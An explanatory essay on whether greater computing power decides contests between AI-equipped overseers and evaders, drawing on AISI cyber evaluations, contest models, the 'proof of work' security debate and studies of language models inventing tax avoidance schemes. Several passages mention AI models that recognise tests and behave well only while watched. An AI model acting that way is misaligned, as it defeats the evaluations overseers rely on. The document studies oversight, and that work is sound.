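# Does the side with more computing power win when AI is used both to oversee and to evade oversight?

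## The argument that more compute wins

Oversight means checking whether people and organisations follow the rules. Tax authorities examine returns, stock exchanges watch trading for signs of manipulation, auditors check company accounts, and governments have recently begun to test AI models for dangerous abilities. Much of this work involves searching large amounts of material for problems. AI systems now do this well, but people with something to hide can buy the same systems.

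The overseer is the party trying to detect or prevent violations, such as a regulator, an auditor, an investigator, or an AI model that monitors another. The evader is the party trying to break or sidestep a rule and get away with it. Evaders include not only criminals but also tax planners who find gaps in the law and AI models that behave well only while someone is testing them.

One prediction is that the side with more computing power will win such contests, and that this will usually be the side under scrutiny. Decent evidence supports parts of this prediction, especially the link between computing power and what an AI system can do.

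### What compute buys

Compute is computing power, measured in arithmetic operations, hours of chip time or the money that either costs. AI needs it at two stages. In training, a developer creates a model by running vast amounts of text and other data through a neural network, a web of simple processing units, and adjusting the connections between the units when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Inference is running the finished model, which uses compute every time somebody asks it a question. Language models read and write in tokens, units of text about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. Companies charge for their models by the token, so an organisation's token budget is roughly the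 inference compute it can afford.

More compute lets a developer train a larger network on more data, and such networks have tended to be more capable, meaning that they perform better at tasks. Developers have acted on this by increasing the compute behind the largest training runs about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the biggest runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

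*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares the scores of 809 language models from 2022 to 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning, with the compute used to train them, allowing for release date and developer. Among the best models, compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of the differences in performance. Across the whole sample, ten times the training compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent.

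Those data stop in March 2025. Since then, developers have drawn more of their gains from inference, by letting a model work on a problem for longer. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured the effect on agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out multi-step tasks. When AISI raised the budget on a set of hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the longest tasks that the best models could complete four times out of five went from about two hours of a skilled person's work to about 14 hours.

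That is a large gain, but it took twenty times the tokens. In its earlier work on hacking tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so going from 50 to 100 million tokens adds roughly as much as going from one to two million. In some kinds of work the gains stop early. On HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks, every model AISI ran stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has just written, and does little where feedback is weak or absent. This matters for oversight because an evader often cannot find out whether a trick has worked until it is too late, and an overseer may never learn what it missed.

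### The argument in steps

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (June 2026) compared society to police who need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already depend on AI to find and patch flaws before someone else's AI finds them. Cotra expects auditors to need AI too if it makes fraud or market manipulation subtler, faster and more frequent. If intelligent drones can hunt people down, the police may need their own drones.

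What worries Cotra most is the case where one company's AI pulls far ahead. The leading developers have been within a few months of one another. But if AI comes to do most of the research that improves AI, a lead of a few months could turn into an enormous gap in capability, and nobody else's systems would be good enough to check the leader's. People might then have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude", Claude being the model made by the company Anthropic. (Cotra proposes two legal requirements on AI companies to head this off.)

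Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, has raised a related concern. "We are moving into a tokenocracy," he told a panel on 2 September 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026). In a tokenocracy, only those with tokens and chips can do the research that would hold AI companies to account. The investigators in an outside inquiry into an incident at OpenAI, for example, worked unpaid and used computing credits that OpenAI supplied.

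Neither of them sets the matter out as a formal argument, and they worry about somewhat different things. Put together, though, their concerns come to something like this:

1. Those who break or sidestep rules will use AI to do it, so overseers will need AI to keep up.
2. AI systems get better at both evading and catching evaders as their users spend more compute on them.
3. Regulated parties have far more compute than their overseers. This is true above all of frontier AI companies, the ones that develop the most capable models of their time.
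4. So the regulated parties will usually win.

The conclusion follows only if the gap in compute matters much more than factors other than AI. Someone could accept all the premises and still expect the overseer to win because of such factors. For example, the law may put the burden of proof on the taxpayer, or an inspector may have the right to enter and read the files.

The gap in computing power between a regulator and a frontier AI company is very large. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates how much compute the biggest developers use in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. It divides a chip's peak number of operations per second by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025 of about 1.74 million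 H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic. These estimates are very uncertain, and OpenAI's figure could be anywhere from about 1.25 to 2.2 million, but no plausible correction would give a regulator as much compute as these companies. OpenAI has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026.

These totals may not be the right thing to compare, because what matters in a contest is the compute each side commits to it. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving its roughly one billion users, and the other half to research and training. A company with a million chips may commit hardly any of them to outwitting a regulator, and may not want to outwit one. But it could redirect many chips at short notice, which an agency on a fixed annual budget cannot do. The totals are therefore better read as an upper limit on the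 compute an AI company could commit than as an estimate of what it does commit.

Outside the AI industry, overseers may have nearly as much computing power as those they oversee, or more. For example, a tax authority might have a data centre, while a restaurant it audits would not.

### Chips, models and money

"More compute wins" can mean that the side with more chips wins, that the side with the better model wins, or that the side with more money wins. People easily confuse these claims because the frontier AI companies have all three advantages. Other parties may have some of them without the others.

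More chips do not guarantee a better model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms, all of which depend on skilled people. It singles out compute for policy largely because governments can see, count and withhold it much more easily than they can an algorithm. OpenAI's GPT-5 did better than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, on a range of tests, although it was probably trained with less compute, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Mertens and colleagues found that compute is the dominant factor in performance only among the very best models. Among smaller models, some developers needed 61 times as much compute as others to get the same results. Even after allowing for developer and release date, the compute efficiency of individual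 models differed by a factor of 41 between the two ends of the range.

An overseer also doesn't have to train its own model. If a developer sells access to its best model, a regulator can use the result of a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars and pay only for the tokens, and from then on only the gap in inference compute matters. If the developer keeps its best model for itself, the regulator can't buy access at any price. Cotra fears this second situation, where the problem is the developer's better model, regardless of who has more chips. The regulator could try to compensate by running a weaker model for longer, but *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, estimates that compensating for a tenth of the training compute takes about 25 times the inference compute. Past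 a certain number of tokens, the weaker model stops improving, and it never reaches the stronger model's best scores.

Organisations with enough money can get chips fairly easily. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used probably under 4 million H100-equivalents, out of perhaps 16 million in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. Five large American technology companies owned 71 per cent of the total that Epoch AI tracks, and several of them rent chips out. A government that wanted more compute for its regulators could rent from the same companies. If it does not, the shortage is due to a lack of funding, which a legislature can fix by appropriating more money, whereas more money would not solve the problem of a model being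 kept secret.

But money also buys lawyers, accountants and time, and did so long before AI. A few days before the panel, *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (Frazier, 2026) had used "tokenocracy" more broadly, for a country in which justice and opportunity go to whoever has the largest AI budget. One of its examples is housing court, where landlords hire attorneys, tenants do not, and landlords win. The landlords' advantage there comes from money rather than computing power. But the essay also reports that when the Stanford law professor Julian Nyarko had law professors compare answers to complex legal questions, they preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's 75 per cent of the time. A tenant who could get answers of that quality for a few dollars would be better off than one with no help, even if the landlord's lawyers spent a thousand times as much on the same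 model.

When the richer side wins a contest, that alone is weak evidence that more compute wins. Stronger evidence would also show that the side spent its money on compute and won because of it.

### A model of the contest

Economists have a standard model of contests in which each side's chance of winning depends on how much effort both sides put in. Gordon Tullock used it in 1980 to study rent-seeking, the effort people and firms spend on winning government favours such as a monopoly. As Hirshleifer restates it in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989), Tullock's formula sets the ratio of the two sides' chances equal to the ratio of their efforts raised to some power. Hirshleifer thought the general idea applied just as well to lawsuits, battles, election campaigns and quarrels between siblings. *Contest Functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2012) sets out a later version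 in which one side has an edge in turning effort into success. Economists have used variants of this version to analyse litigation.

With compute as the effort, the overseer's chance of success is

$$p = \frac{aC^k}{aC^k + E^k}$$

where *C* is the compute that the overseer commits and *E* is the compute that the evader commits. The exponent *k* stands for the returns to compute, that is, how much a side's chance improves when it multiplies its compute. If *k* is close to zero the outcome is a lottery that effort hardly touches, and if *k* is very large the side with more compute wins practically every time. The multiplier *a* is the overseer's built-in advantage, the edge that it has from the rules or structure of the contest whatever its compute. When *a* is 1 neither side has an edge, and when *a* is below 1 the edge belongs to the evader.

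If the evader has 100 times the overseer's compute, and *k* = 1 and *a* = 1, the overseer's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 100), or about 1 per cent, which fits the argument that more compute wins. If *k* is 0.25 instead, the hundredfold lead counts as only about a threefold one, because the fourth root of 100 is about 3.2, and the overseer wins 24 per cent of the time. If the overseer also has a built-in advantage of 10 (*a* = 10), it wins 76 per cent of the time.

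| Returns to compute (*k*) | Built-in advantage (*a*) | Overseer's chance against 100 times its compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 24% |
| 0.25 | 10 | 76% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 3% |

These values are invented to show how the formula behaves. The nearest thing to a measured *k* in the evidence so far is Mertens and colleagues' result for training compute. Odds that rise 2.2-fold with every tenfold increase correspond to an exponent of about 0.34. If that exponent carried over to contests, an overseer with no edge and a hundredth of its opponent's compute would win about 17 per cent of the time. That is a big assumption, because the result comes from exam questions, which don't adapt to whoever is answering them as an opponent would.

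Low returns to compute limit the advantage of an opponent with more compute, but they also limit how much the overseer gains by adding its own. At *k* = 0.25 and *a* = 1, an overseer that doubles its compute raises its chance only from 24 to 27 per cent. A tenfold rise in *a* helps it as much as a ten-thousandfold rise in compute. If contests over rules are really like this, debates about how many chips a regulator should have are mostly about the wrong quantity.

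*a* might reflect the burden of proof, whether one side has to succeed every time while the other needs to succeed only once, and how much access the rules give an overseer to records, models, premises and staff. When the overseer is examining an AI model, test recognition can also push *a* well below 1, because a model that can tell it is being tested can behave differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. The last row of the table illustrates the effect of a low *a*. With an advantage of 0.1, the overseer has a 3 per cent chance of winning even when returns to compute are weak.

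The formula has several faults. It implies that a side which commits nothing loses everything, which is false of oversight because a regulator with no AI still hears from whistleblowers. Hirshleifer raised this objection to Tullock's version and offered an alternative that depends on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio. He thought the ratio form suited something like an open battlefield with full information, and the difference form suited struggles with hiding places and imperfect information, which seems closer to a fraud investigation. The basic formula also leaves no room for a draw, though many investigations end without an answer. Jia and colleagues describe a variant that allows for one. Finally, *k* probably varies even within a single contest. It may be high while a model still has useful things to try on a task and drop to almost nothing once it has run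 out, as happened on the healthcare tasks.

Even so, the formula shows that a hundredfold lead in compute is decisive only if *k* is high and *a* is small, and counting chips can't establish either. Evidence about both should come from contests already under way in software security, tax and stock-market surveillance, and attempts to check the work and conduct of AI models and the companies that make them. Software security looks the most favourable to the argument. Attackers and defenders there already pay by the token, and some people now call the contest "proof of work", meaning that whoever spends more wins, though others dispute the comparison.

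## Finding and fixing software flaws

Nearly all software contains flaws, mistakes that let an outsider do something the owner never intended, such as reading private files or taking over the machine. Attackers look for flaws to exploit, while defenders try to find and fix them first. Both sides now use AI models for much of the searching.

Software security is the best-measured contest between AI-equipped opponents. A break-in either works or it doesn't, so testers can score it with little judgement. They can build a practice network, have a model attack it with a fixed number of tokens, then repeat the test with more tokens or a different model. Nobody can do that with tax fraud or market manipulation, where most successful evaders remain unknown.

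The defender here is the overseer and the attacker is the evader, but the contest is unlike most regulation. A regulator usually has to work out what somebody did from records that somebody else keeps. A software defender owns the system and searches the same code for the same flaws as the attacker, often with the same model. The defender has no burden of proof to meet and nobody to interview. Because few other factors affect the outcome, compute should matter more here than in most contests over rules. If it matters less than expected even here, that is strong evidence against the argument that more compute wins. A large effect, however, may still not apply to regulators.

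### A 32-step break-in

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company did not release it to the public. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how the model did on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take human experts 20 hours.

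Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, and AISI expected it to get further with more tokens.

The Last Ones was a fairly easy target. AISI had planted a way through it, nobody was defending it, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a foothold in them, but AISI couldn't tell how the model would do against a well-defended one.

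### Is security "proof of work"?

The writer Drew Breunig calculated that 100 million tokens of Mythos Preview cost $12,500 per attempt, or $125,000 for all ten attempts. Breunig was struck that the model kept making progress as it used more tokens. If that continues, *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* argues, defenders "don't get points for being clever" and have to use more tokens to find flaws than attackers will use to find and exploit them.

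Proof of work is the system behind Bitcoin and some other cryptocurrencies. Computers compete to find a number that solves a puzzle, and they can do no better than guess, so whoever makes the most guesses wins most often. If security works like this, cheaper tokens won't make it cheaper, because attackers can buy more tokens too. How much a defender has to spend would depend on how much a successful attack is worth, since that determines how much an attacker is willing to spend. Breunig also expects companies to rely more on open-source software, which anyone can inspect and use, because its many users can share the cost of securing it. But a flaw in a widely used program is worth more to an attacker.

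Breunig infers how much a defender has to spend from AISI's measurements of how far an attacker gets with more tokens, but nobody in AISI's test was looking for flaws in order to fix them. The claim that returns weren't diminishing is also easy to misread, because on AISI's earlier hacking tasks, each further gain of the same size required doubling the budget.

Fixing a flaw also differs from mining a coin, because once the defender has fixed it, the attacker can't find it. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a program has one flaw, and that a model needs *T* tokens on average to come across it, with the same small chance at every token. The defender spends *D* tokens searching before the program goes into use and fixes whatever turns up. The attacker then spends *A* tokens. The chance of a break-in is

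$$b = e^{-D/T}\,(1 - e^{-A/T})$$

The first factor is the chance that the defender missed the flaw, and the second is the chance that the attacker finds it if it is still there. If the defender uses three times *T*, the first factor is about 5 per cent, and the chance of a break-in can't go above that however much the attacker uses. Even a thousandfold advantage in tokens would barely help the attacker. So in this simple case the defender has to search thoroughly, which may take far fewer tokens than trying to outsearch everyone who might attack.

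The amount of searching needed grows slowly with the number of flaws. If the program has 100 flaws, all equally hard to find, the defender needs about 7.6 times *T*, instead of three times, to keep the chance that any of them survives below 5 per cent.

The calculation favors defenders in two ways. It assumes that they fix everything they find before the attacker starts, which they often don't, and that both sides' models are equally good at finding the flaw.

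Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and writes as antirez, disputes that second assumption in a reply to the proof-of-work idea. He points out that a computer that keeps guessing at a proof-of-work puzzle is certain to solve it eventually, whereas a model that keeps searching for software flaws is not certain to find them. Running the model repeatedly on the same code produces different lines of thought, but only so many are worth trying. After enough runs, the model stops finding anything new, and the limit is then its intelligence.

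Antirez's example is a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, caused by several mistakes that do harm only in combination. When antirez tried weaker models on it, they sometimes reported one of the mistakes but never identified how they combined. Models of middling strength were less likely to report any problem, because they raised fewer false alarms but still missed the real flaw. On this view, "better models, and faster access to such models, will win".

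In the calculation above, this means that *T* is infinite for some pairs of models and flaws. A defender with the weaker model will then never find the flaw, however much it spends, while an attacker with a better model eventually will.

The evidence from antirez is one flaw and some informal trials, and nobody has tested what a weak model would find if it ran indefinitely. But the two positions are closer than they look. Breunig's equation explicitly assumes that the model keeps finding flaws, and antirez accepts that more runs help up to a point. They disagree about whether people will spend enough to reach the point where more runs stop helping. In April, Mythos Preview hadn't reached it after 100 million tokens.

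### The test in December

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, "Zero Energy", with the security firm SpecterOps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that it had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI tested three OpenAI models on it. GPT-5.6 Sol, the oldest, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs; an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped a twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

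The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The fastest run cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

| Network | Model | Successful attempts | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
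| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | – |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | $12,500 (full budget) |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 (median) |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 (median) |

The three results on Zero Energy are the most informative, because the network stayed the same and only the model changed. GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, its successors always succeeded, and a further improvement in the model cut the cost by more than half. These results fit antirez's view much better than the idea that the bigger spender wins. But they don't prove that GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed however large its budget, which the strong form of antirez's claim requires.

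A jump from never to always may also exaggerate how different the models are, because an attack on a network takes many steps and small differences in reliability compound. A model that gets each of 32 steps right 94 per cent of the time, with no second tries, completes the attack 14 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds 72 per cent of the time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier evaluation by a company that tests AI models, found fairly small gaps between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on separate tasks. Sol scored 94 per cent on simulated network attacks and 85 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, while Astra scored 100 per cent on both. However, the improvement seems to go beyond reliability. Constantin reports that the models that solved Zero Energy formed hypotheses, ran experiments to check them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen before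 on its practice networks.

The $12,500 figure from April and the $168 figure from December don't show how much the price of a given attack fell. The first is a full budget, most of which was spent on failed attempts, while the second is the cost of a typical success. The models came from different companies, which set their own prices. The networks also differed. Zero Energy was the harder one, but AISI had mistakenly given the models more access at the start than it intended. It had also switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work.

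Comparisons on a single network avoid most of these problems. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's announcement, quoted in Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. That is twice the earlier version's 3 of 10, but with so few attempts, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The newer version also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had finished, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's graph, reproduced in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, is better evidence of a trend because it shows newer models getting further through The Last Ones than older ones on the same number of tokens.

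None of this tests Breunig's main claim, which is about how much defenders have to spend. A test would need to give one copy of a model a budget to find and repair the flaws in Zero Energy, have another copy attack the repaired network, and vary the two budgets. The December prices make a bidding war look less likely, at least for a single company network. A company could attack its own network every week at $168 a time, or about $8,700 a year. It would also need a model that wouldn't refuse the work and people to act on the results, both of which are harder to get than tokens.

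### What defenders have in their favour

If better models and faster access decide the contest, AI companies can help defenders by giving them new models first. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to makers of critical software before anyone else, as part of an effort that Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts at more than $100 million. During such a head start, defenders search with the best model available while attackers use worse ones, as the calculation above assumes.

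The best closed models have only a short lead in hacking, and it is shrinking. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are now four to seven months behind, down from six to ten, according to AISI findings reported in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The safeguards on open-weight models are also easy to remove. A competitor can end a lead even sooner, as OpenAI did by launching GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI describes as level with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. No catastrophe followed, and sceptics have taken that as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger.

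The value of early access also depends on who gets it. In April, the US National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute had Mythos Preview, but CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian networks, did not, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. More tokens wouldn't have helped CISA, because it couldn't buy access to the model.

Defenders of commercial software have a second advantage because they hold the source code, the version of a program that people write and can read, while attackers often have to work from the finished product. Open-source software removes this advantage because both sides can read the source code.

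Fixing a flaw also gives lasting protection. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study an arms race between AI-equipped attackers and defenders of the financial system. In their mathematical model, removing a dangerous capability from a system altogether protects it against every future attacker, however skilled, while detection has to improve each time the attackers do. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, but this distinction doesn't depend on them. A company that deletes a flawed feature, for example, no longer needs better and better tools to watch it for suspicious activity.

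Defenders appear to be using these advantages. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that more than a thousand had been fixed in a month in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks at that point.

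### What slows them down

Three weeks later the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models, or with access bought from illegal resellers. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. The attacks succeeded because the victims had neglected basic precautions and AI helped the attackers find such victims quickly and cheaply, not because the attackers had outspent them in a search for unknown flaws.

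After finding a flaw, defenders still have to write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything else, and install it on every affected machine. The company that writes the fix often doesn't control those machines. Once the fix is published, attackers also know that every machine without it is vulnerable. An attacker needs only one way in, and a large organisation may have thousands of systems to protect, including some it has forgotten about.

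Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, explains why AI helps less with this part of the job. An attacker's AI gets clear feedback because an attack either works or doesn't, and a failed attempt has few consequences. A defender's AI often gets no clear sign of whether it has succeeded, and it acts on live systems that people need. If it installs a faulty fix that cuts off remote access for the whole staff, it causes the kind of disruption an attacker would want. A person therefore has to approve each step and answer for it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports Chismon's conclusion that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can".

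This agrees with AISI's finding that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work. It also exposes a weakness in the basic contest model, which assumes both sides get the same returns from compute. In security the attacker's returns are probably higher, at least once the defender moves from finding flaws to fixing them. If so, a defender who uses only as many tokens as the attacker will fall behind, and defenders might do better to spend the money on testing and installing fixes faster.

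Some of the organisations most at risk also have the least reason to act. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, says that energy, water, transport, health and finance companies have strong short-term incentives to connect everything they own to networks. Connection is cheap and raises profits, while the value of resilience is nearly impossible to measure until something goes wrong.

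### The arms race ratio

Having many systems to protect is a handicap. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) works out how large the handicap is and what would offset it, using a contest model of the kind Tullock introduced. The attacker can try several "attack surfaces", which are places where a break-in could start, such as email, laptops or cloud accounts. Each side decides how much to invest in AI.

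Bono's arms race ratio compares how much an extra unit of the attacker's AI raises the risk of a break-in with how much an extra unit of the defender's AI lowers it. Below 1, the defender gets more from an extra unit, and above 1 the attacker does. Before either side has invested anything, the ratio is

$$R_0 = \frac{\alpha N^{\rho}}{\delta_0\, s\,\bigl(1 + \gamma (N-1)\bigr)}$$

The six quantities are:

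- *α*, how much AI strengthens an attack;
- *N*, the number of surfaces;
- *ρ*, how thinly the defender's attention spreads as surfaces are added, from 0 (no thinning) to 1 (a fixed amount of attention divided equally);
- *δ*<sub>0</sub>, how effective the defender's AI is before the attacker adapts to it;
- *s*, how much information about possible attacks the defender can process;
- *γ*, how far a warning on one surface helps to detect attacks on the others, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully).

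The main result concerns *γ*. Suppose attention is fixed, so *ρ* = 1. If warnings on one surface don't help on the others, the ratio grows in proportion to the number of surfaces, and an organisation with enough surfaces is practically defenceless. If every warning is fully useful on every surface, *N* cancels out and the attacker gains nothing from the defender's size. The table gives the ratio for invented values, with *α* = 1 and *δ*<sub>0</sub>*s* = 2.

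| Usefulness of warnings elsewhere (*γ*) | 1 surface | 10 surfaces | 100 surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Even a little sharing greatly reduces the attacker's advantage. With 100 surfaces, raising *γ* from 0 to 0.1 cuts that advantage by a factor of about eleven, and raising it to 1 would cancel a hundredfold increase in the strength that AI gives to attacks. Compute can raise *α* and *δ*<sub>0</sub>, but *γ* depends largely on whether the defender's alarms feed into one system designed to connect them.

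The paper's title refers to what happens once both sides have invested. The attacker's AI strengthens attacks and also learns to get round whatever the defender has installed, so the defender's AI loses part of its value. An attacker gains more from this learning when the defender has installed more, so the ratio moves in the attacker's favour as the defender spends more. Bono argues that it helps for defenders to attack their own systems and fix what they find, which is essentially Breunig's advice, but that this isn't enough because they still have to turn each discovery into a safe change to a working system.

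The model isn't based on data, and nobody has measured *γ* for a real company. It treats all surfaces as alike, though they differ. A ratio below 1 means only that the defender's next unit of AI will do more than the attacker's, not that the defender is winning. The model is mainly about noticing attacks, whereas Breunig and antirez are arguing about finding flaws in code. It can't settle their dispute, but it identifies a built-in advantage that a defender could create without buying more compute.

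A company can connect its own alarms but can't see attacks on others, and many campaigns become visible only when several victims share what they have seen. Bono argues, without deriving it formally, that companies will therefore spend too much on private defences, which partly just divert attackers to other companies, and too little on sharing warnings, which mostly benefits others. Economists usually recommend public money for goods of that kind. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes that the US government help to make some defensive tools open-source, and that Congress pay for important non-profit organisations to find and patch their flaws.

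## Tax authorities and tax planners

Tax codes have flaws much as programs do. Schneier on Security's *Hacking the Tax Code* treats loopholes as vulnerabilities and avoidance strategies as exploits, and describes thousands of tax lawyers and accountants reading every line to find loopholes.

Someone who writes a software exploit can run it and see whether it works, while someone who devises a tax scheme may wait years for a court to rule on it. Tax authorities are also backed by the state, which can order taxpayers to report what they are doing, fine them, and rewrite the rules they are exploiting.

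Tax evasion means breaking the law to pay less tax. A builder who takes cash and doesn't declare it is evading tax, and so is a company that deducts invoices from a supplier that doesn't exist. Tax avoidance means using the wording of the law to pay less than the legislature intended. It is legal if the wording allows it, and for many schemes nobody knows whether it does until a court decides.

Tax evasion depends on hidden facts, so authorities use AI to search returns, bank records and invoices for anomalies, and evaders can use it to make false records look ordinary. Tax avoidance depends on what the law means, and everyone can read the law, so that contest is more like the one over open-source software, where attackers and defenders search the same code.

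### Searching the law for schemes

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, tested how well language models can find and assess tax avoidance schemes. They assembled 36 known US schemes, 29 of them from a public list kept by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS describes such schemes vaguely to avoid showing taxpayers how to carry them out, so specialists had to reconstruct the steps. This took at least nine hours per scheme, and many in the profession charge over $1,000 an hour. At $1,000 an hour, reconstructing all 36 would cost at least $324,000.

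In one test, the researchers removed a single step from a tax scheme and asked a model to fill the gap. The best results matched the missing step slightly over half the time. In a harder test, they gave two models from 2024 only the relevant law, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, and asked for a complete scheme. A tax expert graded the answers from 0 to 3, where 3 meant that the scheme worked under the law provided and made commercial sense. OpenAI's o1-preview got a 3 on 11 of 36 answers and averaged 1.47, while Claude 3.5 got a 3 on 7 of 36 and averaged 1.23.

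One of o1-preview's successes appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund, a pooled investment whose gains and losses pass to the participants for tax purposes, and a straddle, a pair of opposite bets in which one side gains what the other loses. In an invented example, a taxpayer holds 90 per cent of the fund and each side of the straddle moves by $100. The fund first closes the losing side, which gives the taxpayer a $90 loss. The other participants then put in more money, so the taxpayer's share falls to 10 per cent. Later in the same tax year, the fund closes the winning side, and the taxpayer receives only $10 of the gain. The fund breaks even, but the taxpayer has an $80 loss to set against other income. The other participants have an $80 gain, so the scheme saves tax overall only if they pay a lower rate.

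The researchers searched court decisions and IRS documents for an earlier version of the scheme and found none. In a later article, excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy*, they judged that it was "probably a loser in court" and that taxpayers would likely have to report it to the IRS. They still called it a wake-up call because a general-purpose model had produced it from the text of the law, without any IRS data.

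### Telling good schemes from bad

A model that proposes tax schemes is of limited use if nobody can tell which ones work, so Blair-Stanek and colleagues asked newer models to judge schemes by two standards. A scheme is "correct" if the law allows it, and "viable" if there is a reasonable argument for it. Under US law, a reasonable argument may be enough to spare a taxpayer who disclosed the scheme from penalties, even if the scheme fails.

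The researchers then changed one step in each of the 36 schemes so that no expert would call it viable, but the models often called the altered schemes viable.

| Model | Working schemes judged viable | Broken schemes judged viable |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 35 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | 35 of 36 | 20 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 34 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| Llama 3.3 (Meta) | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |

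The first three models were among the best available in 2025, and Llama was an older type of model included as a baseline. None of the three judged a broken scheme correct, but the researchers had kept rewriting the broken steps until this was so, which makes the result less reassuring. Earlier drafts had fooled the models, which invented facts to make the schemes work. The models were also poor at grading schemes that other models had written. Their grades correlated with the expert's at 0.48 for o3 and Gemini and 0.30 for Claude, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

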